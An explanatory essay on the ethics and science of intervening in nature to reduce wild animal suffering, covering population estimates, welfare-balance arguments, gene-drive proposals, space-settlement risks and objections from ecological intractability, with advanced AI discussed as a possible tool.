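# Should a superintelligence intervene in nature to reduce wild animal suffering?

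## What is known about suffering in the wild, and what advanced AI could change

Wild animals go hungry, get sick, carry parasites, freeze and fall prey to other animals, and people can currently do very little about it. If someone builds an AI far more capable than any human, should it intervene in nature to reduce animals' suffering?

Wild animal suffering is the pain and distress of animals living outside human control. Wild animal welfare is broader and covers how well or badly wild animals' lives go for them, including their good experiences. An animal is sentient if it can have experiences that feel good or bad. An animal that is not sentient can get sick and die, but it cannot suffer. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks.

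Philosophers first raised wild animal suffering mostly as an objection to animal rights. They argued that if animals had rights, people would have to save prey from predators, which they considered absurd. As Groff and Ng (2019) recount in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a science of "welfare biology" in 1995 to study three questions: which animals have welfare, whether it is positive or negative, and how people could raise it. These questions still have no firm answers.

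### How many animals there are, and which of them can feel

In *How many wild animals are there* (Reducing Suffering), the essayist Brian Tomasik compiles rough totals for most animal groups and calls them amateur estimates. Better estimates exist for the smallest animals. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) combines thousands of measurements from around 500 sites to estimate the number of soil arthropods (insects, mites, spiders and their relatives), with a stated uncertainty of a factor of two. *Global soil nematode abundance under current and future climate scenarios* (Van den Hoogen, Geisen and Crowther) provides the figure for nematodes, which are tiny roundworms.

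| Group | Estimated number alive | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 8 billion | Reducing Suffering |
| Farmed land vertebrates | 24 billion | Reducing Suffering |
| Birds | 100 to 400 billion | Reducing Suffering |
| Mammals | 100 billion to 1 trillion | Reducing Suffering |
| Reptiles | 100 billion to 100 trillion | Reducing Suffering |
| Amphibians | 100 billion to 100 trillion | Reducing Suffering |
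| Fish | 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion or more | Reducing Suffering |
| Soil arthropods | about 10¹⁹ (10 million trillion) | Rosenberg and colleagues |
| Soil nematodes | 4.4 × 10²⁰ (440 million trillion) | Van den Hoogen and colleagues |

Confidence that animals are sentient is lower for the more abundant groups. *Mitigating Human Impacts on Wild Animal Welfare* reports growing recognition that all vertebrates are sentient, including reptiles. But fishes and invertebrates are the most abundant groups, and *Three preconditions for helping wild animals at scale* points out that many people have assumed they feel nothing. About 95% of soil arthropods are mites and springtails (tiny wingless soil animals), and nobody knows how to study their inner lives, if they have any.

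If only vertebrates count, most of the animals at issue are fish. But if each mite or springtail has a thousandth of the moral weight of a fish, soil arthropods collectively outweigh fish ten to one, even if there are 1,000 trillion fish.

### The argument from high birth rates

The best-known argument that wild animals' lives go badly starts from how animals reproduce. Mammals and birds tend to have few young and care for them. Most other animals are closer to what biologists call r-selected, meaning that they produce very many young, give them little or no care, and lose nearly all of them.

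If a fish lays 10,000 eggs in her lifetime and the population is stable, on average two of her offspring survive to breed. The other 9,998 die before breeding, most of them very young. The philosopher Oscar Horta concludes from cases like this that the typical animal has a short life with little or no happiness and a painful death, and that suffering therefore prevails in nature. A popular essay, *Wild animal suffering is the worst thing in the world*, argues that an animal that lives for about a week cannot have enough good experiences to make up for the way it dies.

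The arithmetic of deaths is hard to dispute. Getting from deaths to suffering takes more numbers, and those are guesses. Suppose that the two survivors live five mildly pleasant years each, which makes 3,650 days of mild pleasure, and that the young feel nothing good before they die. Let *s* be the share of the young that are sentient by the time they die, *d* the number of days that dying takes, and *k* the number of times worse a moment of dying is than a moment of adult life is good. Suffering then exceeds pleasure only if

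9,998 × *s* × *d* × *k* > 3,650.

The figures below describe no real species, but they show how far the answer swings.

| Young that can feel (*s*) | Time spent dying (*d*) | Badness of dying (*k*) | Suffering, in days of mild pleasure | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | Any | 0 | Positive |
| 10% | 10 seconds | 100 | 12 | Strongly positive |
| 10% | 1 hour | 100 | 4,166 | Slightly negative |
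| All | 1 day | 1 | 9,998 | Negative |

If a tenth of the young are sentient and a minute of dying is a hundred times as bad as a minute of adult life is good, the suffering outweighs the good once dying takes longer than about 53 minutes. A larva that a predator swallows at once dies much faster than that, but one that starves may take far longer.

Biologists cannot yet supply the missing values. Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, cite estimates that place the beginning of sentience anywhere from before hatching to several months after birth, depending on the species. They also rework an example of Horta's, the Atlantic cod, which can produce two million eggs. Horta supposes that a tenth of the eggs hatch, that each hatchling has a one-in-ten chance of being sentient, and that each sentient one suffers for ten seconds. That comes to 200,000 seconds, or roughly 2.3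 days. Browning and Veit set against this two survivors that live sixteen years each. They rate the suffering at 100 out of 100 and the adult lives at a bare 0.1 out of 100, and still find pleasure ahead by more than eight to one. (Their own figures give about five to one, which leaves the conclusion standing.)

It does not stand very firmly, though. Lengthen the ten seconds to a minute and suffering comes out narrowly ahead.

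The cod example does show that most animals could have lives with more bad than good without nature as a whole containing more suffering than enjoyment, because the few that survive live so much longer. The pessimistic argument tends to blur these two claims.

### Does suffering outweigh enjoyment?

Ng thought that evolutionary theory could settle this without any measuring of fish. In his 1995 model, enjoyment goes to animals that succeed in breeding and suffering to those that fail. Both feelings cost the body resources, and natural selection favours genes that get the most motivation out of a given cost. Write *E* for the enjoyment of one success, *S* for the suffering of one failure, *C*ᴇ and *C*ₛ for their costs, and *n* for the number of failures per success. Ng assumed that enjoyment and suffering follow the same cost curve, and that each further unit of cost buys less feeling than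 the one before. Selection then comes to rest where

*n* × *E*′(*C*ᴇ) = *S*′(*C*ₛ),

the primes standing for the extra feeling that one more unit of cost would buy. When failures are common, suffering is expensive, because so many bodies have to bear its cost. So each failure hurts less than each success pleases. Ng argued from a diagram that sheer numbers would still win and that total suffering, *nS*, would exceed *E*. He called this the Buddhist Premise, and later writers on wild animals cited it widely.

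Ng drew the wrong conclusion from the diagram, and he and Groff correct it with a simple counterexample. If feeling grows as cost to the power of 3/4, the equation above yields *E* = *n*³*S*. With ten failures for every success, total enjoyment is then a hundred times total suffering. If the power is 1/4 instead, total suffering is between four and five times total enjoyment. For curves of this family, the dividing line is a power of 1/2, and Groff and Ng know of no clear biological evidence about which side real animals fall on. They also try a logarithmic curve, which they think is plausible because perception works roughly that way. With that curve too, either enjoyment or suffering can be greater, although the balance may be worse for animals with more intense experiences.

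Groff explained in a plain-language summary that when early death is nearly certain, there is less selection pressure for it to be agonising, an intuition missing from the 1995 paper. He added that suffering might very well still predominate.

Some readers have relied on that intuition more than Groff did. Lukas Gloor (2026), in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, grants that it may hold for mayflies, which live a day or two as adults and have little use for an undamaged leg, but argues that it fails for sea turtles. Nearly all hatchlings die, but one that survives may need its limbs for fifty to eighty years. A turtle therefore benefits from strong pain from the start, and selection cannot delay that pain until the dangerous weeks are over. Hunger does not fit the theory either, because an animal that grew used to constant hunger would stop looking for food, so the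 feeling has to stay unpleasant however common it is. Gloor also points to internal parasites and arthritis in old age, which cause suffering that serves no purpose and that selection barely affects. Selection would act against chronic bliss, however, since an animal stuck in it would stop doing what keeps it alive.

These are good objections to one optimistic argument, but they do not restore Ng's proof, and Gloor does not claim that they do. He recommends either staying uncertain or studying representative animals closely.

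Browning and Veit make the fullest case that wild animals' lives may be better than pessimists claim. They argue that most predators kill quickly, because live prey may escape, and that even slow kills last minutes in a life of months or years. Fear may also dull pain. Rats exposed to cats become less sensitive to painful stimuli, and a drug that blocks the body's own opioids reverses the effect. The pessimists' lists of hardships also leave out the pleasures of eating after hunger and returning to a warm den after cold, as well as play, courtship, exploring, and perhaps a faint background pleasure in being alive. There is some evidence that birds enjoy singing for its own sake.

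The rats were laboratory animals, however, and the background pleasure is an evolutionary conjecture, much like Ng's. Browning and Veit themselves say that intuition can go either way here and that only measurement will settle the question. Still, their argument removes the presumption that nature must be hellish, which was its main purpose.

No measurement could settle one part of the dispute. Replying to Groff, Tomasik wrote that for him suffering will always dominate in nature, because he believes no amount of pleasure in other animals, or at other moments, can outweigh extreme, unbearable suffering. On that view, the sums for the fish and the cod don't matter if even one animal suffers badly enough. Tomasik thinks most disagreement about the balance of pleasure and suffering in nature comes from differences in moral values like this.

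The balance matters most for deciding whether fewer wild animals would be better. If most wild animals' lives are worse than no life at all, clearing a forest might count as a kindness, a conclusion that alarms nearly everyone who reaches it. The balance matters much less for deciding whether to relieve suffering where it occurs. Browning and Veit are optimistic about wild animals' lives, but they still hold that there is a great deal of suffering in nature and that nobody should simply ignore it.

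### Who works on the problem now

Very few people study the welfare of wild animals. The largest research effort is run by Wild Animal Initiative, a non-profit that funds and conducts studies and tries to build an academic field around them. Its paper *The scope of wild animal welfare science* includes all wild animals, whatever their species or abundance, so common beetles count as well as rare pandas. The group's *Core Concepts* series leaves open whether wild animals have net-negative lives.

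Much of the work is groundwork. Researchers often take hormone levels and similar markers as signs of how an animal feels, and Wild Animal Initiative has been setting out how to test that assumption. Researchers would expose animals to conditions that ought to feel good or bad and check whether the marker responds as predicted. Until someone does this for a species, a stress reading is weak evidence of its welfare.

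In *Working for a future with fewer harms to wild animals* (2023), the advocacy group Animal Ethics calls for far more public attention to harms such as malnutrition and disease, many of which it considers preventable. The paper is mainly for people who already campaign for animals, many of whom need persuading because they think it is kindest to leave wild animals alone.

Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, wrote about more immediate measures while at the think tank Rethink Priorities. In 2022 she examined whether ContraPest, a product that reduces rodents' fertility, could replace common poisons, and warned that a much stronger sterilant would bring risks of overdose and resistance. *Paths to reducing rodenticide use in the U.S.* (Elmore, McKay and McAuliffe, 2023) considers legal routes such as state bans. Elmore has since left the field to found PauseAI US, which campaigns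 for a treaty to halt the development of the most advanced AI. She told the Future of Life Institute that "existential safety is every person and every animal's safety", and that she feels a duty to protect sentient creatures. This view gives animals a stake in whether AI is safe, but leaves open what a safe AI should do about them.

Fertility control and vaccination are among the few interventions already in use. Faunalytics' *Should Humans Prevent Wild Animal Suffering?* reports that rabies campaigns have immunised some wild populations with fairly mild ecological disruption. Both interventions are small in scale compared with the numbers in the table above, and both concern mammals.

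### What AI would speed up, and what it would not

In 2025 Mal Graham, the strategy director of Wild Animal Initiative, published a report on how transformative AI would affect this research. Graham uses "transformative AI" to mean AI tools whose cognitive abilities surpass those of the most highly trained people, a somewhat lower bar than superintelligence. Graham describes the report as an early exploration and does not claim expertise in AI safety.

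Graham sees three bottlenecks. Scientists do not know how sentient most wild animals are or how to measure their welfare. Partly for that reason, they have almost no idea what ordinary life is like for these animals, or how it changes with food, weather or crowding. Without that knowledge, they cannot predict what an intervention would do, and critics of intervention think this problem is permanent.

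AI will probably ease some of these sooner than others. Graham expects rapid progress in thinking and software well before comparable progress in manufacturing and robotics. On this view, modelling and monitoring should both speed up early. More computing power and better methods would allow larger and more realistic models of how welfare varies across an ecosystem. For monitoring, AI already picks out behaviours in long video recordings far faster than a person can, and Graham imagines satellites that track the health of ever smaller animals and microphones sensitive enough to catch one animal's breathing or heartbeat. Elmore had earlier sketched a modest version of this at Rethink Priorities, in which machine learning would use recordings from a network of field microphones to identify species and pick out calls that vary with an animal's emotional state.

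Physiological fieldwork will probably speed up last, because researchers have to catch animals, draw blood, and run experiments to test whether a candidate measure tracks how the animal feels. A program could sort a million hours of birdsong, but the results would show nothing about welfare unless someone had established which sounds go with distress.

Graham therefore advises researchers who expect powerful AI soon to consider leaving modelling problems for it to solve and to focus on slower work, such as experiments and collecting field data. But Graham advises against abandoning the academic field, and puts the chance that AI shortens timelines enough to make field-building a mistake at only 5%. Graham reasons that 500 scientists with ten AI assistants each would probably achieve more than 50 with ten each, and that officials will still need to regard the subject as respectable. Cameron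 Meyer Shorb, the organisation's executive director, is a little less confident. He thinks the most plausible way for the strategy to be wrong is that AI makes academia irrelevant, and he has publicly asked for better ideas.

Faster science would also lead to earlier conflicts over whether to intervene in nature. Conservationists and animal rights advocates mostly want people to leave nature alone, but they currently have little to argue about with those who want to help wild animals, because hardly any interventions are ready. Graham believes that gene drives (genetic changes built to spread through a wild population) could already improve welfare, and worries about spaceflight carrying animals to other planets. Graham thinks these conflicts would become urgent if AI made many interventions possible within a few years.

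Graham would like developers to give AI systems good values towards wild animals, but sees a danger in doing it crudely. An AI told to care about wild animals might, for instance, put guarding their autonomy ahead of their wellbeing. The report's most important warning for AI design, however, is that even a system with excellent values would recommend the wrong things if it reasoned from bad data. The existing data are poor. Data on stress physiology cover only a few species, and stress can rise with pleasure as well as with pain. In the case of cod, a small error could reverse the AI's judgment. An AI with good values that simply added up pleasure and pain would judge a growing cod population a gain if it estimated that hatchlings suffer for ten seconds, and a loss if it estimated that they suffer for a minute.

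## The case for intervening, on Earth and beyond it

### The argument from predation

The basic argument for intervening needs only the claim that some of what happens to wild animals is terrible for them, which hardly anyone in the dispute denies. The philosopher Jeff McMahan applied it to predators in the National Humanities Center's *The Meat Eaters* (2010). It runs roughly like this:

1. Suffering is bad for the one who suffers, whatever causes it.
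2. Anyone who can prevent suffering has a moral reason to do so, even when nobody is to blame for it. People rescue earthquake victims on these grounds.
3. Belonging to another species does not cancel that reason.
4. So people have a moral reason to prevent suffering among wild animals, provided they do not cause something worse.

Five years later McMahan, in *The Moral Problem of Predation*, defended each step. To support the first, he borrows Martha Nussbaum's remark that a gazelle's agonising death is as bad for the gazelle when a tiger causes it as when a human does. He grants that we have a stronger reason not to cause harm than to prevent it, so giving up factory-farmed meat comes first, but we still have a reason to prevent harm.

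The third premise needs more argument. McMahan uses the case of an orphaned baby to challenge the idea that an animal's pain counts for less because the animal lacks self-awareness and reason. A genetic condition will keep the baby's mind at a newborn's level for the few months she has to live. She lacks those capacities too, yet few people would say that her pain matters less than an adult's. If it doesn't, a clever dog's pain doesn't either. McMahan accepts that suffering often does more lasting damage to a person than to an animal, so humans may still come first. Opponents can reply that being human matters in itself, but McMahan knows of no plausible account of why it would.

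In the 2010 essay, McMahan wrote that "we have reason to desire the extinction of all carnivorous species", as long as plant-eaters could replace them without an ecological upheaval that did more harm than predation does. A kill can last a quarter of an hour or more, and predators must eat often. The predator's enjoyment does not make up for the prey's suffering, because a zebra loses all its future meals to give a lion one. McMahan thought it would be unwise to try to eliminate predators with the science of the day, because herbivores might then multiply until they starved. But he expected ecology to advance, and recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933.

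McMahan thinks people can already choose whether to restore the Siberian tiger population or let it disappear. Only a few hundred of the tigers remain, and their ecosystem has long since adjusted to having so few. He thinks the suffering of the tigers' future prey counts in favour of letting them disappear, unless another predator would take their place.

### A duty to act, or to find out how

Horta (2010), in *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes*, concludes that anyone concerned about animals should try to intervene in nature. He argues that only a speciesist, someone who discounts an animal's interests because of its species, could reject this. But someone who gives a cod's pain full weight could still refuse because she expects any intervention to make things worse.

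Horta and McMahan also favour different remedies. McMahan limits his argument to prey whose lives are worth living, so an animal that escapes a predator gains more good life. Horta is concerned with the huge majority of animals that die soon after hatching, having had little or no happiness. Saving a fish larva from a predator achieves little if it starves two days later. If Horta is right about these lives, most of the gain would come from fewer larvae hatching, and removing predators could make things worse.

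Johannsen (2020), in *Editing Nature*, would ideally change how animals behave, turning carnivores into herbivores and species that abandon thousands of young into species that raise a few. His second choice is to remove animals' capacity to suffer. He bases this option on experiments in which researchers engineered mice that still sensed pain but minded it less. He ranks extinction last because it would deprive some predators of the chance to raise young, and because he thinks a world with many flourishing animals is better than a nearly empty one. He makes an exception for parasites that feel nothing.

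The three also disagree about what people owe animals now. Horta thinks people should already be trying to help, and expects further research to widen what they can do. McMahan claims that people have a strong moral reason to help, but not that they have an obligation, and thinks they should speed up the science. Johannsen is committed to helping on a large scale, but only after research in stages. Scientists would begin with insects, which he considers probably not sentient, then move to laboratory mice engineered not to suffer, and only later try anything on wild rodents. He adds that the harm to laboratory animals is unjustified if safe methods are unlikely ever to work, so his case for starting the research depends on whether genetic engineering is likely to succeed.

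### Pearce's abolitionist project

The British philosopher David Pearce wants to use biotechnology to end all suffering, in humans and other animals. He calls this the abolitionist project. In Gizmodo's *The Radical Plan To Phase Out Earth’s Predatory Species*, he proposes either letting predators die out or altering them until they no longer want to kill. He would not miss predators himself, but for people who would, he suggests lions that eat cultured meat and wear tracking devices. Contraceptive vaccines would keep herbivore numbers down, as predators, famine and disease do now. Critics call this hubris. Pearce answers that no animal wants to be eaten alive and that humans already interfere massively with nature.

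Pearce's most distinctive proposal, in BLTC's *Compassionate Biology*, is to make whole species less sensitive to pain by spreading mild variants of SCN9A, a gene that helps nerve cells send pain signals. People who inherit a broken copy from both parents feel no pain, which is dangerous because they do not notice injuries. Milder variants leave people with an unusually high pain threshold and few other problems. The gene also affects smell, so a low-pain mouse might be worse at finding food or noticing a cat. Pearce admits this and wants contained trials first.

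To spread such a variant he would use a gene drive. An ordinary gene passes to about half of an animal's offspring, while a gene drive passes to nearly all of them. The usual design relies on CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place:

1. Researchers insert the new gene into an animal, together with the genes for the cutting tool.
2. The animal mates with a wild one. Each of their young has one modified chromosome and one ordinary chromosome.
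3. In the young animal, the tool cuts the ordinary chromosome at the matching spot.
4. The cell repairs the cut by copying from the modified chromosome. Both chromosomes now carry the drive, so nearly all of the next generation inherits it, and the process repeats.

Let *q* be the share of gene copies in the population that are unmodified. If animals mate at random, a fraction *q*² of them inherit an unmodified copy from both parents. With perfect copying, only those animals pass on unmodified genes, an assumption that *Catch me if you can* (2018), a mathematical study of how to reverse a drive, also makes. If the drive costs its carriers nothing and no animal is resistant, the unmodified share is therefore squared in every generation. Starting from 99%, it falls like this:

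| Generation | Unmodified genes | Drive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% |
| 1 | 98% | 2% |
| 3 | 92.3% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 72.5% | 27.5% |
| 7 | 27.6% | 72.4% |
| 8 | 7.6% | 92.4% |
| 9 | 0.6% | 99.4% |

An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at around 1%.

Pearce expects a gene drive to transform a fast-breeding insect species in two or three years, a small vertebrate species in two or three decades, and elephants in two or three centuries. He thinks that because the smallest animals breed fastest, gene drives reverse the order people had assumed, in which elephants would get help first and insects would have to wait for superintelligence or mature nanotechnology. The smallest animals may be the easiest to alter, but nobody knows which gene would make a springtail's life better.

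### What gene drives can do so far

Real gene drives do not copy themselves perfectly, but imperfect copying alone does not stop them from spreading. *Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations* gives copying rates from 37% to over 99% across four species, with most of the variation in fruit flies. Even at 37%, a drive starting at a frequency of 1% would pass 99% in about 25 generations if nothing else went wrong.

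Fitness losses and resistance are more serious problems. In cage experiments with a malaria mosquito, *Experimental population modification of the malaria vector mosquito, Anopheles stephensi* found copying rates of 95% in females and 98% in males. But each copy of the drive lowered the insects' fitness by about 8%, and females with two copies were infertile. Some cut genes also healed in a form that still worked but could not be cut again. Natural selection favours such a gene over a drive that lowers its carriers' fitness. Low-pain drives are vulnerable to this because animals that feel less pain will probably be injured more often. Pearce expects such drives to break eventually, and would release new versions to overwrite the broken ones.

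Scientists have made drives of this type work in fruit flies, several kinds of mosquito, a crop moth, yeast and, to some extent, mice, but nobody has yet deployed one in the wild, according to *Finding the perfect promoter for Cas9 in homing gene drives*. Malaria control is the most likely first use. Tanzanian scientists have built a gene-drive mosquito, according to *Decoding Life* (2026), an article on the genetics education blog GeneBites. In November 2026, the news site SciDev.Net reported in *Malaria control* that gene-drive research was nearing Africa and asked who would control its risks and rules.

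Almost none of this work is for the animals' own sake. *Gene Drive Development* (Wells and Steinbrecher, 2023) surveyed proposals for species other than insects up to October 2022. Of 37 targets researchers hoped to reach in the wild, 33 were species they wanted to suppress or wipe out, often because they were invasive. One exception was a plan to make wild deer immune to chronic wasting disease, a fatal brain illness. Even in mice, the most advanced designs had not fully worked in the laboratory.

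Pearce's budget looks far too low against this record. He estimates that reducing a species' suffering would cost $10,000 or less, and that a happy biosphere would cost several hundred million dollars. Those sums might pay for making the gene drives once everyone knew which ones to make, but they leave out the research, which is nearly all of the task. Johannsen says experiments on sentient animals can begin only once safe drives are likely to work. That condition remains unmet for mammals, though mosquitoes give him some grounds for hope.

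Pearce (2025) wants AI involved, and in *Darwinian Hellworlds and Cosmic Rescue Missions* he imagines it running drones, sensors and gene-editing laboratories across the planet and adjusting animals' fertility remotely. Yet he holds that digital computers, however clever, are "zombies" that cannot be conscious because they cannot bind separate bits of information into a unified experience. This is a minority theory, and Pearce calls part of it a testable conjecture. If he is right, a digital superintelligence could not suffer, but it would also have no first-hand idea of what suffering is. Pearce asks how such a machine could tell which creatures feel anything, and leaves the question open.

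### Tomasik's case for changing attitudes first

Brian Tomasik shares Pearce's horror at nature but would start with advocacy rather than engineering. In his essay *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2009, since revised), he advises animal advocates to spread concern about wild animals, beginning with philosophers, scientists and other activists who are likely to listen. He is wary of quick fixes because ecosystems are complicated and people have often misjudged them.

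Tomasik's main reason is that future technology could multiply wild animal suffering as easily as prevent it. People might terraform Mars so that animals from Earth could live there. They might send microbes to lifeless planets in the hope that life will evolve, which is called directed panspermia. Or they might run computer simulations of nature so detailed that the simulated animals suffer. How people use these powers will depend on what they care about when they gain them, so Tomasik wants to influence their values now. Early concern for wild animals would also speed up research into helping those on Earth.

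Tomasik and Pearce therefore want different things from technology. Pearce hopes for a living world full of bliss and wants the tools to create it soon. Tomasik mainly wants less suffering, and thinks preventing animals from existing may often be the kindest option. He would prefer AI and neuroscience to advance slowly enough for institutions to keep up.

Pearce and Tomasik disagree most sharply about space. Pearce hopes that AI will fly "cosmic rescue missions" to planets where animals suffer as they do on Earth. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, replies that nobody has found such planets, that their inhabitants might feel nothing, and that environmentalists might want them left alone. Planets that could support life may also far outnumber those that already have it, and sending microbes to seed them would be much easier than sending a rescue mission. Tomasik thinks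 there is about a 70% chance that space settlement would cause more suffering than it prevents, but this is a personal estimate based on no data, and he says he is unsure whether it would. He doesn't try to stop settlement because he thinks suffering reducers would lose that fight. He thinks they should instead offer to cooperate with its supporters in exchange for safeguards.

### Why space worries people more than Earth does

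Longtermists hold that effects on the far future matter most, because nearly everyone who will ever live is still to come. Some of them also hold a suffering-focused ethics, which gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. This group regards space settlement as the greatest danger, because people might seed other planets with wildlife. If Earth's wild animals suffer an amount *S* each year, intervening on Earth could prevent at most *S* a year, but the number of planets that people might seed has no comparable limit. A 1% chance of creating 1,000 planets like Earth adds an expected 10*S* a year, ten times the most that intervention on Earth could prevent.

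Gary O'Brien argues in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* (2022) that the likely suffering of any animals that evolved is a strong reason not to seed planets with life. Asher Soryl and Anders Sandberg also urge restraint in *To Seed or Not to Seed* (2025), because the welfare of those animals is so uncertain. The arithmetic supports their caution only if the animals' lives would be bad enough. Someone who expects wild animals to enjoy their lives on balance would conclude from the same arithmetic that seeding planets is one of the best things people could do.

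One hopeful reply is that wild nature would be scarce in the galaxy even if a superintelligence faithfully served human wishes and had no particular concern for animals. People would want its help to make themselves, their families and their descendants flourish. They like nature too, but over the past two centuries they have repeatedly given it up for things they wanted more. If they go on doing so, they will use very little of the galaxy's matter and energy to recreate jungles. Those jungles would contain suffering only as a by-product, while the rest of the galaxy would be designed for flourishing, so the good should greatly exceed the bad.

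The historical evidence is weaker than it looks, because people cleared much of that land when they needed food, and a civilisation with whole solar systems to spare might keep wilderness as a luxury. Seeding also takes few resources, so a few enthusiasts could send out microbes without the rest of humanity funding it.

Microbes seeded on other planets would probably not have time to evolve into animals. That took around three billion years on Earth, and an expanding civilisation would probably reach the seeded planets and put them to other uses long before then. Tomasik himself allows that terraforming may never matter much, since digital minds would not need air or soil. But he also doubts that human values will steer the settlement of space at all, and if they don't, an argument based on what people want is not very reassuring.

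The argument depends most of all on the assumption that suffering does not greatly outweigh flourishing. Let *f* be the share of resources that goes to wild nature, and suppose that a unit of resources produces as much suffering there as it produces flourishing elsewhere. If a unit of suffering counts *w* times as much as a unit of flourishing, the future is good on balance only when

1 − *f* > *w* × *f*.

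If nature gets a thousandth of the resources, the future is good on balance for anyone who sets *w* below 999, and most people would set it far lower. But for Tomasik, no amount of happiness elsewhere makes up for unbearable suffering, so no value of *w* is high enough. Even one planet of starving animals is too many for him, and a thousandth of ten billion planets would be ten million.

The formula also treats everything outside nature as pure flourishing. Tomasik fears that an advanced civilisation would run programs that suffer, as simulated creatures or as parts of larger AI systems, and competition for resources would not prevent this if such programs were useful.

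Even if the scarcity argument succeeds, it doesn't address the suffering of animals alive now. An AI that served only human wishes might leave parasites and winter hunger in Earth's forests because people like the forests as they are.

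## The case against intervening, and the replies

Some opponents think intervention would fail, leaving animals to suffer as much as before or more. Others would object even if it worked, because they think it would destroy something valuable or that nobody has the right to run wild animals' lives. A superintelligence might know enough to avoid failure, but that should worry the second group more, since it could then carry out the intervention they object to.

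### Nobody can predict the results

The philosophers Nicolas Delon and Duncan Purves, in *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable* (2018), accept that people should prevent suffering in the wild if they can do so without making matters worse. They argue that for large interventions nobody can meet that condition, now or in the foreseeable future. They have no quarrel with freeing a deer from a fence, but such rescues barely touch the total. Their argument runs roughly like this:

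1. An ecosystem can settle into any of several states, which ecologists call regimes, and a disturbance can tip it from one into another.
2. Where it ends up depends on its history as well as its present condition, so the change is hard to foresee. Some regimes are degraded, and the amount of suffering in them varies widely.
3. Ecosystems withstand disturbance better when several species do the same job, because one can cover for the loss of another.
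4. Large interventions against suffering would remove some of this cover and make ecosystems less predictable.
5. So there is no reason to expect such an intervention to reduce suffering rather than increase it.

Delon and Purves test this on two gene-editing proposals. One is Johannsen's plan to make prolific species have fewer young. He cites a study of wall lizards in which only 48 of 194 young reached sexual maturity. Delon and Purves reply that large broods allow such species to recover from a bad year. If the lizards had fewer young but were no hardier, they might die out, and their predators might starve. Johannsen would feed the predators on engineered plants, but the predators might then compete with their former prey for food. They might also keep hunting, as well-fed cats do.

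The other proposal, from Pearce and McMahan, is to turn predators into herbivores. Top predators affect species all the way down the food chain. For example, Delon and Purves say that the Siberian tiger, which McMahan might let disappear, supports many other animals. They also warn that several gene drives released together could have untested combined effects. A second drive might overwrite a faulty one but would not necessarily repair the damage to the ecosystem.

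But if we know so little that an intervention seems as likely to help as to harm, its expected effect on suffering is zero, which is no reason to forbid it. Delon and Purves therefore add a moral argument. If predators starve because someone altered their prey, that person has caused their deaths, and most people think causing harm is worse than allowing it. Delon and Purves accept that preventing enough harm could justify causing some, but think nobody can promise that an intervention would prevent enough.

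In *The Ethical Implications of Wild Animal Suffering for Conservation and Wildlife Management*, Tristan Katz (2025) replies that the distinction between causing and allowing harm settles the question only if intervening is as likely to do harm as good. Many people accepted pandemic lockdowns, and would accept some wars to stop a genocide, although both harm innocent people. Katz thinks the same reasoning can apply to nature once there is better reason to expect intervention to do good than harm.

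He also finds the usual appeal to past disasters unconvincing. Settlers brought stoats to New Zealand to control rabbits, and the stoats ate native birds. But the settlers weren't trying to help animals, and nobody knows what the stoats did to the total amount of suffering. This is a fair reply, but it also supports Delon and Purves, because people who can't tell how an intervention affected suffering even afterwards are in a poor position to predict it. The economist Tyler Cowen has argued that getting rid of Europe's wolves clearly reduced suffering and caused no ecological disaster. Delon and Purves reply that nobody knows whether suffering rose or fell.

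Mal Graham thinks critics apply this standard unfairly. *If wild animal welfare is intractable, everything is* (2025) uses the example of window collisions, which may kill over a billion birds a year in North America. Patterned glass would prevent many of these deaths. But a bird that avoids the window gains perhaps one or two years of life, eats insects throughout, and probably dies to a predator, so nobody knows whether animals as a whole would be better off. Global health programmes affect wild animals too, yet their supporters usually judge them by their effects on humans. Graham argues that if health workers may set aside effects they cannot trace, people who help birds may do the same.

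That is a good answer to someone who funds health programmes but calls wild animals a hopeless cause. It is a weaker answer to someone deciding whether to release a gene drive, because the release could be consistent with their other choices and still be dangerous. Delon and Purves concede that their argument may also count against other interventions in nature.

### Missing models, or chaos?

Delon and Purves end by asking for better models, which suggests that they don't regard the problem as hopeless in principle. They recommend what conservationists call adaptive management, which means trying something small, measuring the result, and revising the plan before trying again. They also suggest building several models on different assumptions and trusting the predictions the models agree on. But a model simple enough to cover many ecosystems is too vague to guide action in any particular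 one, and a more detailed model has to be reworked for each new ecosystem. They leave open whether adequate models are possible, but are tempted to think that further research would achieve little.

A superintelligence would change much of this. A few hundred ecologists could never build a separate model for every lake and forest, but an AI that could also run the sensors might do it routinely. Small, unmeasured differences could still determine which regime an ecosystem fell into, and intelligence cannot replace missing measurements. But an AI that could monitor an ecosystem constantly and correct problems as they arose would not need to forecast the next century.

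Human behaviour is another source of uncertainty. Delon and Purves point out that the future climate depends on what people do, which they consider impossible to predict. An AI powerful enough to manage the world's ecosystems would probably also influence much of that behaviour, which would make its forecasts more accurate but would reassure few people.

The knowledge objection is therefore strong against people acting now and much weaker against a superintelligence. A superintelligence would still need a way to tell whether a springtail feels anything and, if so, what it feels.

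### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Trial and error works only if people can reverse their errors. Katz proposes charging each intervention for the risk that they can't. Its value is

*W*(*s*) − *λ* × *P*.

Here *W*(*s*) is the expected gain in welfare from taking action *s*, *λ* is the risk of permanent ecological change, and *P* is the "irreversibility premium", the value of the opportunities that such a change would close off. Katz compares species and soils to the pieces of a Lego set. People may one day know how to build ecosystems in which animals live well, and each species or soil lost before then limits what they can build.

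Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intervention would add 100 units of welfare and that *P* is 1,000. Its expected value is 50 units if the risk of permanent damage is 5%, zero if the risk is 10%, and −100 units if the risk is 20%.

A later journal article, *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026), takes the same cautious approach. According to Faunalytics, it also counts habitat disturbance against an intervention, because disturbed habitats tend to favour animals that breed fast and die young. If those animals have the worst lives, a poorly executed intervention could increase their number.

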